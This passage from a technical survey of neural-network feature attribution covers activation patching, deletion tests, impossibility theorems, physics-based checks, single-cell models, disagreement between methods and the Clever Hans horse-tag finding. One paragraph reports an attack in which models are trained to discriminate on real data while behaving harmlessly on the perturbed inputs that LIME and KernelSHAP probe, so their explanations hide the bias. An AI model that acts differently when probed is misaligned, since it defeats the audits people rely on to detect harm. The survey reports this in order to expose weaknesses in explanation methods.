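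RelP approximated activation patching more closely than attribution patching did across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. The improvement was largest for feed-forward layers and for the vectors that residual connections carry. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP.

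Ignoring effects on the denominator of normalisation gives better estimates, and one likely reason is that patching makes large changes, while a gradient describes small ones. Suppose normalisation divides $(3,4)$ by its length, and patching changes the first entry from 3 to $-3$. The length stays at 5, so the first output falls from 0.6 to $-0.6$, a change of $-1.2$. The gradient gives an estimate of $-6\times0.128=-0.768$, while freezing the denominator at 5 gives the exact change, $-6\times0.2=-1.2$. The frozen estimate would also have been wrong if the patch had changed the vector's length.

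The experiment used sentences from three templates and one kind of question, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find the parts of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. The sets of features it found accounted for the model's behaviour about as well as those found with Integrated Gradients, and took less computation to find.

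RelP freezes the attention weights, so, like CP-LRP, it assigns no relevance to a component that affects the answer only by changing where a later head attends. Activation patching would detect that component's effect.

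## Testing attributions against changes to the input

RelP can be checked against activation patching because both concern the effect of replacing one activation. Attributions to input features usually have no such reference to check against. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, note that the true importance of each feature is typically unknown for the models people want to explain.

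An analyst can test attributions by changing the input, running the network again and comparing the result with what the attributions imply. The rerun establishes how the network responds to that change, but whether an attribution should predict the response depends on what the attribution is supposed to mean.

### Deletion tests

The most common test of this kind is the deletion test, also known as pixel-flipping:

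1. Compute the attributions and rank the features from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature, or a small group of them, with a neutral value such as a black pixel or a mask token.
3. Run the network and record the score.
4. Move down the ranking, leaving the earlier features replaced, until none remain.
5. Average the recorded scores, which gives the area under the deletion curve.

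If the ranking is good, the score falls early and the area is small. Studies that delete features in both orders often report the difference between the two areas, where larger is better:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{least relevant first}}-A_{\text{most relevant first}} .$$

Taking the difference reduces the influence of damage that any deletion would cause, whatever the order.

The replacement value can decide the outcome. In the example network at $(2,1)$, Integrated Gradients ranks $x_2$ first and the $z^+$ rule ranks $x_1$ first. The scores before deletion, after one deletion and after two are:

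| Deleted first | Replace with 0 | Replace with 1 | Replace with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ (Integrated Gradients) | 4, 1, 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 13, 10 |
| $x_1$ ($z^+$ rule) | 4, 5, 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 10 |

Integrated Gradients scores better than the $z^+$ rule if the replacement value is 0, the same if it is 1, and worse if it is 3. The score also depends on how the attributions rank the inputs, not on the size of the attributions. Gradient times input, leave-one-out and the Shapley value also rank $x_2$ first, so they receive the same score as Integrated Gradients.

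Deletion also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier may mislabel a photograph with hundreds of black squares even if the squares cover nothing important. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that this effect can account for all of an attribution's apparent success. Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network without the top-ranked features, so that its training data includes inputs with gaps. But retraining produces a different network, which may learn to use other features that carry the same information. Another option is to fill the gaps with plausible content from a generative model, which then needs checking too.

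In some fields, features cannot change independently. Higgs and colleagues point out that physical laws tie atmospheric variables together, so changing one alone produces impossible weather. They suggest altering physically coherent groups of variables instead.

Explanations based on artificial inputs can even hide what a model does on real data. LIME, an explanation method, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from similarly altered copies. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models to discriminate on real data but behave harmlessly on the altered copies, so that the explanations looked harmless too.

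Finally, deletion tests favour methods that resemble them. The first drop in the curve is the leave-one-out score of the deleted feature, so no method can beat leave-one-out on that step if the test and leave-one-out use the same replacement value. The test of *DeltaTrace* likewise used the method's own replacement token. But in the experiments with BERT, leave-one-out scores separated the two deletion orders less well than LRP did once many tokens had been deleted, so the advantage need not last.

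### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict the effect of a modest change to one feature. A person who was refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods cannot reliably predict such effects.

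Suppose an analyst sees only the attributions and has to choose between two descriptions of how the output depends on $x_j$ within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, such as "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the probability of a correct choice in the worst case among models that fit the first description, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. The theorem states that, for any rule the analyst uses,

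$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1 .$$

Flipping a coin also achieves a total of 1. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, relative to one baseline or to the average output over many.
- The method is linear in a limited sense. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The baseline values of $x_j$ sometimes lie outside the neighbourhood in question.
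- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain functions that follow either description near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions if the descriptions are themselves piecewise linear.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value meet the conditions on the method.

The proof exploits the freedom to change a model far from the input. If a model depends only on $x_j$, the first two conditions fix the attribution of $x_j$ as the output minus its baseline value. Take these two models of one feature:

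$$A(x)=\tfrac12x,\qquad B(x)=\tfrac32x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Models $A$ and $B$ both output 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$, so every complete method with a baseline of zero gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But at $x=2$, increasing the feature raises the output of $A$ and lowers the output of $B$. An analyst who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model it came from.

The example network shows the same gap. Relative to $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients assigns $x_1$ a credit of $\tfrac43$ out of the output of 4. But with $x_2$ fixed at 1, the output is 4 for every $x_1$ from 1 upwards, so small changes to $x_1$ do not affect it. The credit is correct as a share of the rise from 0 to 4, but it does not mean that increasing $x_1$ would raise the output.

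An attribution of zero can mislead too. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. In the example network, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero, but setting $x_1$ to 0 raises the output from 4 to 5.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, and attributions may be more reliable for a trained network. However, they can also mislead in the average case, even for very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider $f(x)=ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $n\ge2$ and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baselines average zero and their $n$th powers average between $\tfrac12$ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs with probability between 25% and 50%.

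They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 inputs per network. The two tasks were to determine whether raising a feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the correct answers, they varied the feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of Shapley-value methods, performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing, though the features were single pixels.

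The gradient has an advantage here because, by definition, it describes the effect of small changes. In the example network, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is zero, which is correct because $x_1$ has no local effect.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect with over 90% probability and no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical only for narrow questions.

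The theorem assumes that the function alone determines the attributions. It therefore does not cover methods that depend on the chain of layers, but those methods are not safer. The comparison of $A$ and $B$ uses only completeness, so it also applies to DeepLIFT, and in the example network the $z^+$ rule gives $x_1$ even more credit, $\tfrac83$.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features can also fail when features are correlated, even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

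### Systems with known equations

Simulated data allow a stricter test, because the researcher knows the process the network should have learned. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system. Their network has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU units. It takes the system's three variables and predicts their values 0.25 time units later, with errors of less than 1% of the normal range of variation.

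They computed the true Jacobian (the derivatives of the future state with respect to the present one) from the equations, then put it into the formulas for the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients to get three references.

They compared seven explanation methods with the references at 500 points. Each attribution method best matched the reference for its own family. Signs agreed with the matching reference in 90–100% of cases and with the other family's in 65–76%. The gap was larger for sizes, which had correlations of 0.86–0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19–0.33 with the other. LRP with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ was an exception and fell below the range for matching references. It discards negative contributions, which matter in a system governed by opposing forces.

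Forecasts could be best where the explanations were least accurate because small errors grow slowly in the calmer parts of the system. A network can forecast well there even if its derivatives are wrong. Elsewhere, the system stretches small differences strongly in one direction, and the network needs the right derivatives to forecast well. For six of the seven methods, explanation error fell as this stretching became more lopsided, with rank correlations between $-0.46$ and $-0.80$. Forecast error rose slightly, with a correlation of 0.23.

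This experiment tests the network more than the methods. A network's gradient is exact for that network, so a mismatch with the physics means the network learned different dynamics. Because each reference is computed with a method's own formula, a good match does not show that the formula divides credit correctly.

### Choosing propagation rules by measurement

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, used deletion tests to choose an explanation method before drawing any conclusions from it. They studied models that read the activity of a cell's genes. Cell2Sentence adapts a language model to read gene names in order of activity, and scGPT is a transformer that reads each gene's name together with its activity. A linear classifier on top of each model predicted the type of cell. They measured $\Delta A$ for the score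 of the predicted type:

| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT (blood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, frozen attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

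They chose frozen attention weights for the Gemma2 model and AttnLRP for the other two. Integrated Gradients nearly matched LRP on one model and did worse than a random order on another, so a method's result on one network is a poor guide to its result on another. When a method is chosen for its deletion score, that score is not independent evidence for the method, and the weaknesses of the deletion test also affect the choice.

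Known marker genes provided independent evidence for the attributions. The genes LRP ranked highest included known markers of each cell type more often than chance would predict, and more often than the genes ranked highest by activity did. For 22 subtypes of blood cell, the match with known markers was weaker when the classifier was wrong.

In a harder test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes and a known network of which genes regulate which. A model based on scGPT learned to predict how a cell responds when an experimenter alters one gene. Removing the input that identifies the altered gene cut the correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance that LRP assigned to this input had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the resulting changes in the output, so LRP correctly measured how much the model relied on it.

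The attributions were much less informative about the regulatory network. Relevance traced back to the altered gene's activity identified its direct targets only modestly better than chance and did not show whether the effects were positive or negative. These weak results are partly due to the model, which predicted exact gene activity less accurately than a baseline that always predicts the average altered cell.

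The choice of control also mattered. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues assumed knowledge of only the six most strongly affected genes per alteration, the attributions did clearly better than randomly chosen targets. But they did no better against the true network than against networks rewired at random with the same number of links per gene. The attributions had identified genes that respond strongly, not the genes that the altered gene controls directly. With only the weaker control, the result could have been mistaken for evidence of direct control.

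### Disagreement and what to report

Analysts usually have to choose between methods without any such reference. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explanations. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about the top features, their order and their signs, and 24 did not consider the numerical values comparable between methods.

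Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six methods on four datasets. Agreement varied so widely that a single average would hide the range. On a news classifier, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the 11 top-ranked words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

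Some of the disagreement is legitimate. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. They should differ, because the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each input and the second divides the output among the inputs. Users generally did not resolve disagreements by considering what each method measures. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, they relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

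Sarpong and Commey propose checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then that they use the same baseline and the same definition of a missing feature, and then how large their approximation errors are. Only a difference that survives these checks counts as substantive disagreement. They also ask authors to report ten items, shown here for the Integrated Gradients attributions $(\tfrac43,\tfrac83)$ of the example network:

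| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Model and explained output | Example network, $y=4$ at $(2,1)$ |
| Features and display | $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, with signs |
| Baseline | $(0,0)$ |
| Meaning of a missing feature | Set to its baseline value |
| Path or sampling | Straight line |
| Axioms satisfied | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, implementation invariance |
| Approximation error | None (exact integral) |
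| Dependence on parameters | Changing the output weights to $(2,0,0)$ gives $(4,2)$ |
| Faithfulness and stability | Deleting $x_2$ first gives 4, 1, 0; at $(4,1)$ the share of $x_1$ is $\tfrac87$ |
| Known weaknesses | The share of $x_1$ does not predict small changes |

For the eighth item on the checklist, Sarpong and Commey expect a randomisation check on a real network. The checklist lets another researcher reproduce an attribution and see what it was compared with, but it does not show whether the attribution suits the question.

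Retraining a network can change its attributions even when the attribution method stays the same. If two features carry the same information, one network may rely on the first and an equally accurate network on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete at once. Averaging over many trained models restores stability but no longer ranks the correlated features against each other.

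### A discovery confirmed by editing photographs

Attribution maps can be useful without being right about every pixel if they suggest something an experiment can check. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known case. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

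Two image classifiers recognised horses almost equally well in Pascal VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. A neural network had an average precision of 81.6%. A Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in an image and feeds the summary to a linear model, had 80.5%. But the neural network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the dataset was built.

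Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older model classified it as a horse.

These edits avoid the main weakness of deletion tests. Most horse pictures have no tag, so a picture without one is an ordinary photograph, and the edit removes the whole tag at once instead of pixel by pixel. The edits would be convincing evidence even if an unreliable method had produced the map, because the map was used only to decide where to look.

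Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps automatically. For horses, the groups corresponded to a horse with its rider, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and the hurdles of show jumping. The grouping also exposed a fault in the neural network that their own inspection had missed. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the strips added to make each picture square, which repeated the border pixels and were usually plain blue sky. Filling the strips differently strongly affected the network's output.
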